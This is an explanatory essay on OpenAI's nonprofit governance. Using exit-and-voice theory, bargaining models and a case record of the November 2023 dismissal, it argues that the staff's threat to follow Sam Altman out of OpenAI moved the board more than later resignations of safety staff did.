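# Why departures over AI safety moved OpenAI less than the staff threat to leave with Sam Altman

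## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the ways staff can press it

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit, to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity without the need to earn a financial return. It has since raised billions of dollars from investors through a company that the nonprofit's board of directors controls. Employees do not elect that board, but they can press it by arguing with it or by leaving.

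On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Three days later, as the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, about 700 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. By November 22 the board had given in. From 2024 onward, a number of OpenAI's safety staff, the employees whose main work is to reduce the risks of AI systems, also left, but no comparable concession followed. The two groups overlapped: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, signed the letter, and Fried and Reiter count both among the safety-minded researchers who later left. The safety departures had less effect even though both groups withdrew skilled work or threatened to, and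 the safety staff's concerns were closer to the board's legal duty. Employees' power to leave may therefore mainly protect commercial continuity, meaning the existing leadership, products and funding plans, and do little to promote caution.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI ran on donations at first, raising $130.5 million according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from former employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In March 2019 it announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise such sums and still serve its mission (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Most of the staff moved to the subsidiary, which began with around 100 people working on capabilities (what AI systems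 can do), safety and policy.

Investors and employees could profit from the subsidiary only up to a limit. For first-round investors the limit was 100 times their investment, so $1 million could return at most $100 million, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, later committed up to $13 billion, and came to own 49 percent of the operating company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calculates that with a limit of 100 times, a $13 billion investment would reach its cap at $1.3 trillion, so OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the limit cost Microsoft anything. The cap therefore did little to weaken anybody's interest in the company's next valuation.

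Owning a stake in OpenAI gave neither Microsoft nor the staff a vote on the nonprofit's board. Only the directors can elect or remove directors under the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so they choose their own successors. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the board and can sue directors who neglect their duties. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose. As a rule, only fellow directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Even donors cannot sue in Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated. Fried and Reiter found no sign that the directors had any obligation except to carry out the mission, and they describe people in such a position as agents without principals. A board that has a legal duty to a stated public purpose, and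 not to investors, is a mission board.

On paper, OpenAI's mission could require it to abandon its own business. The 2019 company owed its primary duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles in which OpenAI promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

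Altman presented this structure to Congress as a strength in May 2023, six months before the board dismissed him. *Not for Private Gain* reproduces the safeguards he listed. The nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit side, and every director had to act for the mission. The principal beneficiary was humanity, not the investors. Most directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. Binding commitments capped profits, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI the company built.

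Employees accepted the same order of priorities in writing. Their paperwork opened with a notice, in a big purple box, that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake. To keep money from swaying the board, OpenAI let only a minority of directors hold stakes at one time, and barred those who did from voting where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. It could hardly apply such a rule to the workforce, since it had created the subsidiary partly to offer recruits "startup-like equity". The notice also did not oblige anyone to stay, so an employee who thought the board was wrecking the company could concede that the directors were within their rights and still resign.

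*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who is essential to a company and also holds a large stake in its future profits. Startups create superstakeholders because they rarely have the cash to pay for scarce engineers and computing power. A sale of OpenAI employees' shares in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Outside shareholders who dislike a decision can complain or sell, while superstakeholders can withdraw something the company needs to operate, in this case the employees' skill or Microsoft's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. On this argument, the founders guarded against shareholders, who posed little threat, but gave the profit motive to people with much more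 power to act on it.

The argument explains the staff's power to hurt the board better than it explains their motives. Equity is one possible motive, but employees may also have trusted Altman or thought his dismissal unfair, and the chapter's account of November 2023 is openly speculative. Fried and Reiter worry about a different danger, that directors who answer to nobody will do too much and damage both the investors and the mission. The two analyses are compatible because the board had almost complete legal authority over the company but very little control over the people and computers that made it valuable. The nonprofit still has that legal authority. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, called the OpenAI Foundation since a reorganisation in October 2025, appoints every director of the operating company and can replace them at any time.

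### Exit and voice

OpenAI's structure gave employees no formal way to overrule the directors. Three of the eight directors in 2019 worked at OpenAI, but they were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who led the company and had not been elected by staff. An employee who believed the board had betrayed the mission could at most ask an attorney general to act. Any other pressure was informal, and such pressure is usually described in terms from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman.

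Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up to try to improve it, which he called voice. Employees use exit when they leave, or threaten to leave, because of how the organisation is run. Their voice ranges from a memo to a manager to a petition or a newspaper article. Voice gives managers more information than exit does. When ten engineers resign in a month, their managers know that something is wrong but may have to guess what.

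Hirschman also thought that easy exit tends to weaken voice, and his example was a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality notice the decline first and move their children to private schools, but they are also the parents who could have told the school exactly where it was failing. Those who remain are less able or less inclined to press for improvement, and the school is publicly funded, so it has no financial reason to respond when students leave. The same could happen to a safety team, because the researchers most alarmed by a company's conduct are likely to leave first and take the most detailed criticism with them. The comparison is imperfect, since OpenAI competes for talent and loses something when good researchers leave. But how much it loses depends on how much its leaders value the particular work that stops.

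Those in charge may even welcome the departures. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, where they caused less trouble. But as more people left East Germany in 1989, many who wanted to stay took to the streets, and Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that exit and voice had worked together there. Resignations from a company can likewise remove its critics or prompt the colleagues who stay to protest, and it takes evidence from each case to tell which happened.

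Hirschman was thinking mainly of customers, who lose little by changing brands. An employee who quits gives up a salary and perhaps a career with one organisation. Managers also have authority over employees and may treat critics as disloyal, so loyal staff may keep quiet, although Hirschman expected loyalty to encourage people to speak. AI developers, at least, could leave unusually easily. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that demand for their skills was booming and that OpenAI employees who quit would soon have found work.

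### Conditional threats and completed departures

A conditional threat is a statement that people will leave unless a specific demand is met. It combines exit with voice, because the decision-maker learns what the staff want and risks losing them by refusing. A completed departure is a resignation that has already happened, so a concession can no longer prevent it.

Game theory helps explain why a threat to leave can move a company more than a departure. Scott Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats exit as a costly decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by choosing a suitable policy. Voice is costly too, but it earns the members a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. Suppose that losing a research team would cost a company $50 million and meeting the team's demand would cost $10 million. While the team is still deciding, the company can save $40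 million by agreeing. Once the researchers have left for good, the company can't avoid the $50 million loss, and meeting their old demand would only add $10 million to it.

Completed departures can still have effects. They may convince managers that others will follow, though the pressure then comes from the expected resignations. Former employees can also speak to journalists, legislators or courts, perhaps more freely than before. This voice after exit should be assessed separately, because a company that ignored a resignation may still respond to later testimony. A resignation can even work as a threat if the person offers to return on stated terms, because the decision-maker could still gain something by giving way.

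### A test of leverage

Leverage is the ability to make a decision-maker do something it would not otherwise have done. Headcounts and headlines are poor measures of it, because a large walkout may achieve nothing and one indispensable person may get a policy changed without outsiders hearing about it. Five questions help compare cases as different as a letter from 700 people and a single resignation.

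1. What did people demand? "Reinstate the chief executive" is something a board can grant or refuse. A resignation over lost trust may be entirely justified and still leave the company with nothing definite to concede.

2. Of whom did they demand it? At OpenAI a chief executive could delay a product or give a safety team more computing power, but only the board could replace the chief executive, and only directors could replace directors. A demand that goes to someone without the power to meet it tests very little.

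3. By when? A deadline forces a choice. Without one, leaders can promise a review and wait for attention to move elsewhere.

4. What changed? The best evidence is an act that outsiders can check, such as a director's resignation, a new contract term or a postponed release. A promise counts for less until the company has kept it.

5. Would it have changed anyway? This is the hardest question, and often the answer is only a matter of probability. If a company announces a safety committee a week after a resignation, it may have planned the committee for months. In November 2023 Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return at the same time as the staff, so the letter cannot take all the credit for the board's retreat. Silence is ambiguous too, since managers who drop a risky plan after a resignation have little reason to announce it.

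## Theory: what makes a threat to leave effective

A decision-maker who faces a threat to leave has to compare the losses from conceding and refusing. Conceding brings a more or less certain loss, c. Refusing brings a loss, L, only if the staff carry out the threat, which has some probability p. If the decision-maker cares only about average losses, conceding is better when p × L is greater than c.

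All three quantities depend on who is deciding. L includes only losses that the board or the chief executive would mind, and p is their own estimate, so a bluff works if they believe it. c includes whatever they think they would give up, such as money, authority or a plan they believe in. It also includes any further threats they expect to invite by giving way.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented company would lose 100 if all its staff left and 30 if it met their demand, in arbitrary units that are not estimates for OpenAI. Suppose also that the loss from departures grows with the square of the share who leave, so L = 100 × (share leaving)², because colleagues can cover for a few missing people but not for most of the company.

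If 95 percent of the staff threaten to leave, L is 90.25, and the company should concede once it thinks the chance of a walkout is above about 0.33. If 3 percent threaten to leave, L is 0.09, and the company would refuse even if it were certain they would all go. With this formula, a group needs about 55 percent of the staff before L exceeds 30.

The squared loss is only an assumption, and it makes threats from small groups look weak. The table also shows the calculation with a loss proportional to the number who leave, and then with a small group whose work the company cannot do without.

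| Who threatens to leave | How the loss grows | Loss (L) | Chance of a walkout needed if conceding costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of staff | with the square of the share | 90.25 | above 0.33 |
| 3% of staff | with the square of the share | 0.09 | no chance is high enough |
| 95% of staff | in proportion to the share | 95 | above 0.32 |
| 3% of staff | in proportion to the share | 3 | no chance is high enough |
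| 3% of staff, doing essential work | set at 60 | 60 | above 0.5 |

The threat of a near-total walkout works under both the proportional and the squared loss. The small group's threat fails under both only if the company can operate without the group and the group asks for enough. If the 3 percent asked for something that meant a loss of only 2 for the company, a proportional loss of 3 would make their threat work once the chance of a walkout passed two in three, though they would still get nothing with the squared loss. So a small safety team could have real leverage over decisions where giving way would do the company little harm, or over any decision if the company cannot operate without the team.

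The shape of the loss matters more when some signatories would not follow through. Suppose 95 percent of staff sign and the company expects exactly half of them to leave. With the squared loss, losing 47.5 percent of staff gives a loss of about 22.6, and the company should hold out. Suppose instead there is an even chance that all the signatories leave and an even chance that none do. The average number of departures is the same, but the expected loss is about 45, and the company should give way. With a proportional loss, the two situations are equally threatening. Staff who can convince the board that they will leave together are therefore in a much stronger position than the same number deciding separately, at least where the company can absorb a few departures.

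### Dependence on the people who leave

A good outside option raises p but doesn't change L. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, made this point with a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken a benefit from the citizen, who can leave, put up with the loss, or take on some burden to protest. If the citizen protests, the government decides whether to give the benefit back. It does so only if the citizen would otherwise leave and it values keeping the citizen more than it values the benefit.

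In their game, people can also lose influence because their outside option is too good. Suppose someone values the lost benefit at 10 and leaving at 8, and protesting takes effort worth 3. A successful protest would leave them with only 7, so they leave without protesting, even if the government would have backed down. AI researchers with several job offers may be in this position. When they resign without making a demand, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met one, so later cases of silent resignation are weak evidence about what a company would have conceded under pressure.

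L can be negative if the decision-maker would welcome the departure. Rulers have welcomed their opponents' exile, and Levine observed in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that many bureaucrats also like to see people leave, because it reduces their workload. An executive who regards a safety team mainly as a source of delay might feel the same way about its resignation. The team would then gain no leverage by becoming more likely to leave. The executive might still worry about the effect on recruitment or regulators, but then the threat depends on how other people react.

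In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (1993), the economists Stole and Zwiebel modeled how a firm's dependence on its staff affects pay. In their model, any employee can quit, and either side can reopen pay negotiations, at any time before production begins. They assumed that the firm and each employee split the gain from continuing to work together. When one person quits, the firm loses that person's output and must renegotiate pay with the remaining employees, who may now be harder to do without.

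Workers can get more by threatening to leave together than by bargaining separately. Suppose a firm's first worker would produce 4 units alone, a second would add 2, and neither could earn anything elsewhere. A lone worker would get half of the 4 units, which is 2. If the firm had both workers and one left, it would lose 2 units of output and have to raise the other's pay to 2. Stole and Zwiebel's formula therefore gives each of the two workers 1.33, or 2.67 together. If they bargain as one and threaten to leave together, the firm could lose all 6 units, and they get half, which is 3.

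If the numbers are reversed, so that the first worker produces 2 and the second adds 4, either worker can destroy most of the output by leaving alone. The two then get 3.33 in total by bargaining separately, but only 3 by bargaining together. Stole and Zwiebel concluded that a union helps workers when each additional person adds less than the one before, and hurts them when each adds more. A union would help at the invented company with the squared loss, where a single resignation barely matters and most of the staff's power comes from acting together. A small team in which every member must approve a release would be closer to the reversed example, since one refusal could stop the work.

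Employers can weaken a threat to leave in advance by hiring extra staff. Stole and Zwiebel found that a firm whose workers can renegotiate their wages hires more people than it would if wages were fixed, because spare staff weaken each person's position. In one of their examples, a single worker produces 6 units, a second adds only 1, and both could earn 2 elsewhere. The second worker is not worth hiring for output alone, but hiring them lowers each worker's wage from 4 to 2.33 and raises the firm's profit from 2 to 2.33. Redundancy has a similar effect on a threat over policy. If other teams can take over a safety group's evaluations, the group has lost much of its leverage before any dispute starts.

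The model also assumes that the firm cannot hire replacements between the dispute and the start of production, perhaps because training takes time. The workers' leverage lasts about as long as it takes to fill their jobs. A walkout that would stop work immediately therefore threatens an employer far more than the same number of resignations spread over two years, which the employer can handle one at a time.

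The model has two limitations. It concerns wages, which a firm can raise by any amount, while a chief executive either returns or does not. Also, *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio, 2018) showed that the sequence of negotiations Stole and Zwiebel proposed does not produce the division of profits they derived from it, and suggested a different sequence. The figures for the two workers hold if each pair splits the difference, but the order of negotiations can change how the profits are divided.

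Automation may further reduce a lab's dependence on its staff. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that threatening to leave works only if leaving creates a problem the lab can't solve by other means. The post predicted that AI would take over more and more of junior safety researchers' work, and that the shortage of safety talent might last only another 12 to 18 months. The same argument applies to any employee whose work AI can do, including the engineers who build products. Automation would weaken safety researchers' threats more than those engineers' threats only if safety work became replaceable sooner, or if executives were more willing to accept a poor substitute for it.

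### How a threat gathers support

So far the size of the group has been fixed, but employees decide whether to join partly by watching one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) described each person by a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for them. Strikes were one of his examples. Striking with only a few others is dangerous, so he expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join than teachers with tenure would.

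His main illustration was a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. Then Granovetter changed one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join just one rioter, so no one else riots.

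If a proportion r of the crowd has joined so far, the proportion in the next period is F(r), the share of people whose thresholds are at most r. The process stops when F(r) equals r. The two crowds have almost the same average threshold, yet one outcome is a hundred times as large as the other. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

That warning applies to a letter signed by nearly everyone at a company. Some signatories may feel strongly, while others may sign because their whole team has or because people would notice a missing name. A failed petition is just as hard to interpret, since many people may have supported it but waited for others to sign first. The almost 700 signatures are good evidence of the threat OpenAI's board faced, but much weaker evidence of how many employees would have acted alone.

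Employees also give up less by joining a conditional threat than by walking out. A signatory keeps the job for the time being, and each new name makes it less practical to retaliate against any one person. As the list grows, the board raises its estimates of both p and L. An offer of work for everyone, such as the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff, lowers many thresholds at once, because those who leave can expect to keep their colleagues as well as their income. People who leave over safety may have good individual prospects but no common destination, in which case each must decide without knowing where the others will go.

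Granovetter's model requires a choice with two options, such as whether to sign a letter. A wish for more caution must first become a specific proposal, and researchers may disagree on whether that should be slower releases, more computing power for safety research, or an outside audit. Each proposal may attract fewer people than share the general worry, which would leave a gap in the sequence of thresholds.

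### Why caution is harder to demand

Staff can see within hours whether a board has reinstated a chief executive, but they may need a year to find out whether a company has become more careful. The company can therefore save money by only appearing to give way. Suppose that real caution would cost the invented company 30 and a vague promise 2. If the staff cannot tell the difference, the company will make the promise. By the time they find out, some will have left and others will have moved on to new projects, so they will have to assemble the coalition again. Employees who foresee this may think a threat isn't worth making.

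Staff can narrow their demand to something outsiders can check, such as publishing test results two weeks before release or providing a fixed amount of computing power by a stated date. But a company can meet a narrow demand without changing its general conduct. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the same difficulty with tying pay to safety. The chapter notes that safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have outsized influence over what employees earn.

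Reinstating an executive is a single act, though a board could later reverse it. A company that agrees to be careful must bear the cost again with every release, often while competitors go ahead. This makes c larger for many safety demands, especially when caution matters most, because delaying a valuable product costs more. A demand for commercial continuity, by contrast, usually requires the company to carry on with plans it has already funded.

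However, the difference in c should not be exaggerated for November 2023. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats, and the board had to take back the chief executive it had just removed. That was a large concession for people who took their legal duty seriously. If the model describes their decision correctly, they gave way because p × L had become very large, not because c was small.

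Once some employees have left, only the resignations that might follow should affect the company's decision. In the invented company with the squared loss, suppose 3 percent have already resigned. Losing another 60 percent would add about 39.6 to its loss, so the company should spend 30 to prevent those departures only if it thinks the chance of them is above three in four. A handful of resignations would rarely justify that belief.

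Unlike employees who have resigned, strikers still have jobs, so they can stop work until the company meets a condition and then return at once. The company loses their work each day until then. In *What if AI safety employees unionised*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant mentioned that staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had begun to consider "research strikes". But a strike puts pressure on the company only if it needs the research during the strike. The damage from stopping long-term safety work may not appear for years, and managers under commercial pressure may be willing to wait.

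### What a company loses with its dissenters

Departures also change the group that will face the next dispute. If the instigator leaves Granovetter's crowd, no riot starts, even though the other 99 people would each have joined one. A safety researcher who resigns over the company's conduct has shown a low threshold for acting, and colleagues who would have acted alongside one other person may now have nobody to join. The company may seem calmer afterwards even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

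Recruitment can then shift the balance further. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) examines how people with a social conscience can influence a polluting firm. It looks mainly at investors who sell their shares and customers who stop buying, and argues that boycotts by workers are conceptually similar. Selling shares lowers the firm's value, which gives its managers a reason to clean up. But the lower price attracts investors who care less about pollution, and their purchases undo part of the effect. In the model, only the most socially responsible people choose to leave. Unless they are willing to bear most of the cost of cleaning up, the only stable outcome is that nobody leaves and no firm changes.

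Similarly, a company that loses the researchers most worried about safety can hire people who worry less, although a researcher's skills are harder to replace than an investor's money. The departures put some lasting pressure on the company if it has to pay more to attract replacements. But if plenty of able candidates will come at the old salary, very little pressure remains, and the company's internal debates include fewer people inclined to object.

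Broccardo and colleagues found that voice often does better than exit. If most shareholders are even slightly socially responsible and can hold a binding vote, they choose the outcome that is best for society. A shareholder with a small stake in each of many firms loses almost nothing when one of them cleans up, so even a slight concern for society is enough to decide their vote. OpenAI's staff had no such vote. They could petition, but managers can ignore a petition unless the signers might leave. The paper's case for staying and speaking up depends on formal power, which a safety team would first have to obtain.

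Resignations can also encourage the people who stay to speak out. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, resigned with a public warning about the race to build powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees then publicly confirmed some of what he had said, one of them Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. Coxon's departure made it easier for others to speak, but this gain in voice was not by itself a concession from the company. Anthropic has also presented itself as the laboratory most concerned with safety, so its staff may find it easier to agree with a critic than staff at a company where the criticism is less welcome.

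### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

None of this explains why a large group of staff would side with the business rather than with a board trying to restrain it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* offers a financial explanation. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time.

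Hart and Zingales's argument, as the chapter sets it out, begins with a company that avoids a profitable but polluting process. A bidder who plans to use the process offers the shareholders a high price. Many of them dislike pollution, but each owns so little of the company that their decision hardly affects the result, so they don't feel responsible for it and they sell. Directors who want to keep control adopt the polluting process before a bidder can arrive. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so they can end up adopting the process even without a bidder.

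Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist by moving power away from ordinary shareholders, for instance to a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI largely did this, but the chapter argues that the profit motive returned through its superstakeholders.

Employees do not usually push a company to put profit above everything else, because low wages raise profits, and a worker on a fixed salary gains little from a risky strategy but may lose a job if it fails. For employees with equity, a large possible gain can make up for that risk. OpenAI's developers could also easily find other work, so they had less to fear from low pay or layoffs than most employees. They had had few chances to sell their shares. When the board dismissed Altman, according to the chapter, outside investors were pulling out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering whether to value the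 company's equity at zero. A sale went ahead in February 2024, after Altman's return.

The directors did not answer to shareholders and were far from the company's daily work, so they may have misjudged how the staff and Microsoft would react. Once the staff and Microsoft acted together, refusing their demands put the entire organisation at risk. In the model, L was very large even for a director who cared nothing for profit, because a nonprofit can't pursue its mission without researchers or computers.

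The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita pointed to a related weakness in December 2023. According to Matteo Gatti's 2024 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Tallarita thought that hiring Altman directly would have let Microsoft in effect buy OpenAI without paying its shareholders. OpenAI's restrictions applied to the company, and its people could have taken their knowledge to an employer without those restrictions. This adds to L for a mission board, because if the staff leave, the board loses control of the work it exists to supervise, and that work may continue under someone with fewer obligations. A director could therefore have conceded for the sake of caution, believing that a weakened board inside OpenAI was better than no board.

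The superstakeholder argument is still speculative, as the chapter states, but comparing employees would help test it. If equity was the main motive, employees with large unsold holdings should have signed sooner and at a higher rate than recent recruits with few shares. If everyone signed at the same rate, trust in Altman or pressure from colleagues would be more likely explanations, though a cascade of the kind Granovetter described could hide the difference by leading almost everyone to sign.

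Equity can also make a threat to leave more or less believable. Someone who resigns may give up unvested shares. When the company's valuation is rising, that makes leaving expensive, so managers can reasonably doubt that many people will do it. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff risked their shares becoming worthless if they stayed and the board prevailed, so leaving would have cost them much less than usual. Safety researchers hold equity too, but their disputes with management often arise when the business is doing well and a product is close to release, which is when they have the most to lose by leaving.

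## Case record: the staff threat of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three were Altman, Sutskever and the chair, Brockman. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Three directors had left earlier, so four votes were enough to remove Altman.

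Much of the evidence about what followed comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. The jury watched video depositions by Toner, McCauley and Murati, and Sutskever testified in person. None of them was a neutral witness. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had lost them their board seats, and Murati had founded her own AI company. Sutskever ran a competing laboratory but still owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Text messages from the weekend also became public, and on several points they are better evidence than anyone's memory.

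### The dismissal

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He set out his case in a 52-page memo to the board. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another, Fortune (2026) reported from the trial. Murati had given him much of the material, including screenshots, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

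On November 16 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call at about noon the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company in protest. Several senior researchers then resigned that evening. Microsoft learned of the decision moments before the public did.

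The directors announced, without giving examples, that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him.

### The weekend negotiations

Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its partnership with OpenAI on Friday. Fried and Reiter report that it privately pushed hard for Altman's return, as did Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's senior managers were also negotiating with the board to bring him back. The directors had faced two days of pressure from investors and executives before they received the staff's letter.

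Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them, whom Sutskever later identified as Toner, replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Her answer was a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents, since the Charter already committed the company to stop competing in some circumstances, but it was bound to alarm people who had spent years building the company. When employees quoted the remark in their letter on Monday, they wrote "would" instead of "could", which made a general point about the mission sound more like a judgment on OpenAI. Sutskever remembered Toner speaking very directly, so the employees' wording may be accurate. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

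The directors looked for a way to keep the organisation going without Altman. They discussed merging with Anthropic and possibly having its chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Toner testified that she had thought this worth considering among a set of difficult options (Field and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). The talks were very brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have given the board new leaders and computing power, but it would still have depended on OpenAI's researchers staying.

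By Sunday, November 19, the board seemed open to taking Altman back, and he visited the headquarters on a guest badge. D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on who should sit on a new board. According to Altman's messages to Murati, he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told D'Angelo that the proposal didn't work. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. They told employees in a memo that dismissing Altman had been "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

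Hours later Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. He testified that he was worried because a few departures had turned into talk of founding a new company. He wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft. His offer therefore protected Microsoft's investment whatever the board decided, and it gave OpenAI's staff a place they could go together.

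### The letter

Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and Field quotes several of them. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". So Altman knew about the letter before the board received it, and was discussing when to send it with Murati, whose name would come first among the signatures. Hundreds of employees had their own reasons to sign, but the letter was also part of Altman's negotiation with the board.

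WIRED published the full text of the employees' letter on November 20 in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The employees complained mainly about how the directors had acted. They wrote that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her. They also appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of undermining it. They did not discuss whether Altman had been honest with the board.

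The signatories demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. They first said that they "may choose to resign", but two sentences later said that they would do so "imminently" unless the board complied, though they set no date. They added that Microsoft had assured them of positions for every OpenAI employee.

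The number of signatures rose so quickly that published figures differ by the hour they were taken. An early report, Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023), put it at about 500. By 5:10 p.m. Eastern time that day, 738 of roughly 770 employees had signed. By the end of Monday the figure was 747, or 97 percent, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and Field gives a later total of more than 750. The 700 that Fried and Reiter cite is thus a count from partway through Monday.

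Only about 23 employees had not signed the letter by Monday night, so no large group can have stayed out. Sutskever signed, although he had voted to dismiss Altman and helped lead the superalignment team, which worked on the safety of future AI systems. Murati signed despite having supplied much of the evidence against Altman. The signatures therefore don't show which employees worried about safety.

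The organisers knew that the group could still scatter. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement that would bring the team together, saying it was important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". She meant Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk, who had started his own AI company. If the researchers had gone to several competitors, Altman and Microsoft would have lost them as well as OpenAI.

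### The board's retreat

Early on Monday Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time. She thought so, because Sutskever had signed. But the other three remaining directors still opposed Altman's return and could outvote Sutskever. On Tuesday The Irish Times reported that employees and investors had failed to change their minds.

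The board announced Altman's return on November 22. It met most of the demands, with some changes.

| What the staff demanded | What happened |
|---|---|
| All four remaining directors resign | Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor became chair; the economist Larry Summers joined, and Hurd did not |
| Altman's reinstatement | He returned as chief executive at once and rejoined the board in March 2024 |
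| Brockman's reinstatement | He returned as president, without a seat on the board |

The outgoing directors kept one of their own on the board and kept Altman off it for a few months. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct. A law firm carried it out and found in March 2024 that his behaviour had not required his removal. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, which the staff had not asked for.

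Altman already knew both people the employees named for the board. Before his dismissal, he had proposed Taylor, a technology executive, as a director. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman, and recalled that Taylor himself may have raised the problem of their connections. Hurd, a former congressman, had served on the board before. Toner testified that Altman had wanted to give Hurd's campaign several hundred thousand dollars while expecting Hurd to return as a director, and that Altman dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

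At the end of November, Taylor (2023) wrote that the new board would focus on stabilising the company, finding more directors and improving governance. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who later worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

Altman has since called the episode its own kind of governance failure. In a podcast interview that California Insider quotes, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work".

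### What the directors had not told the staff

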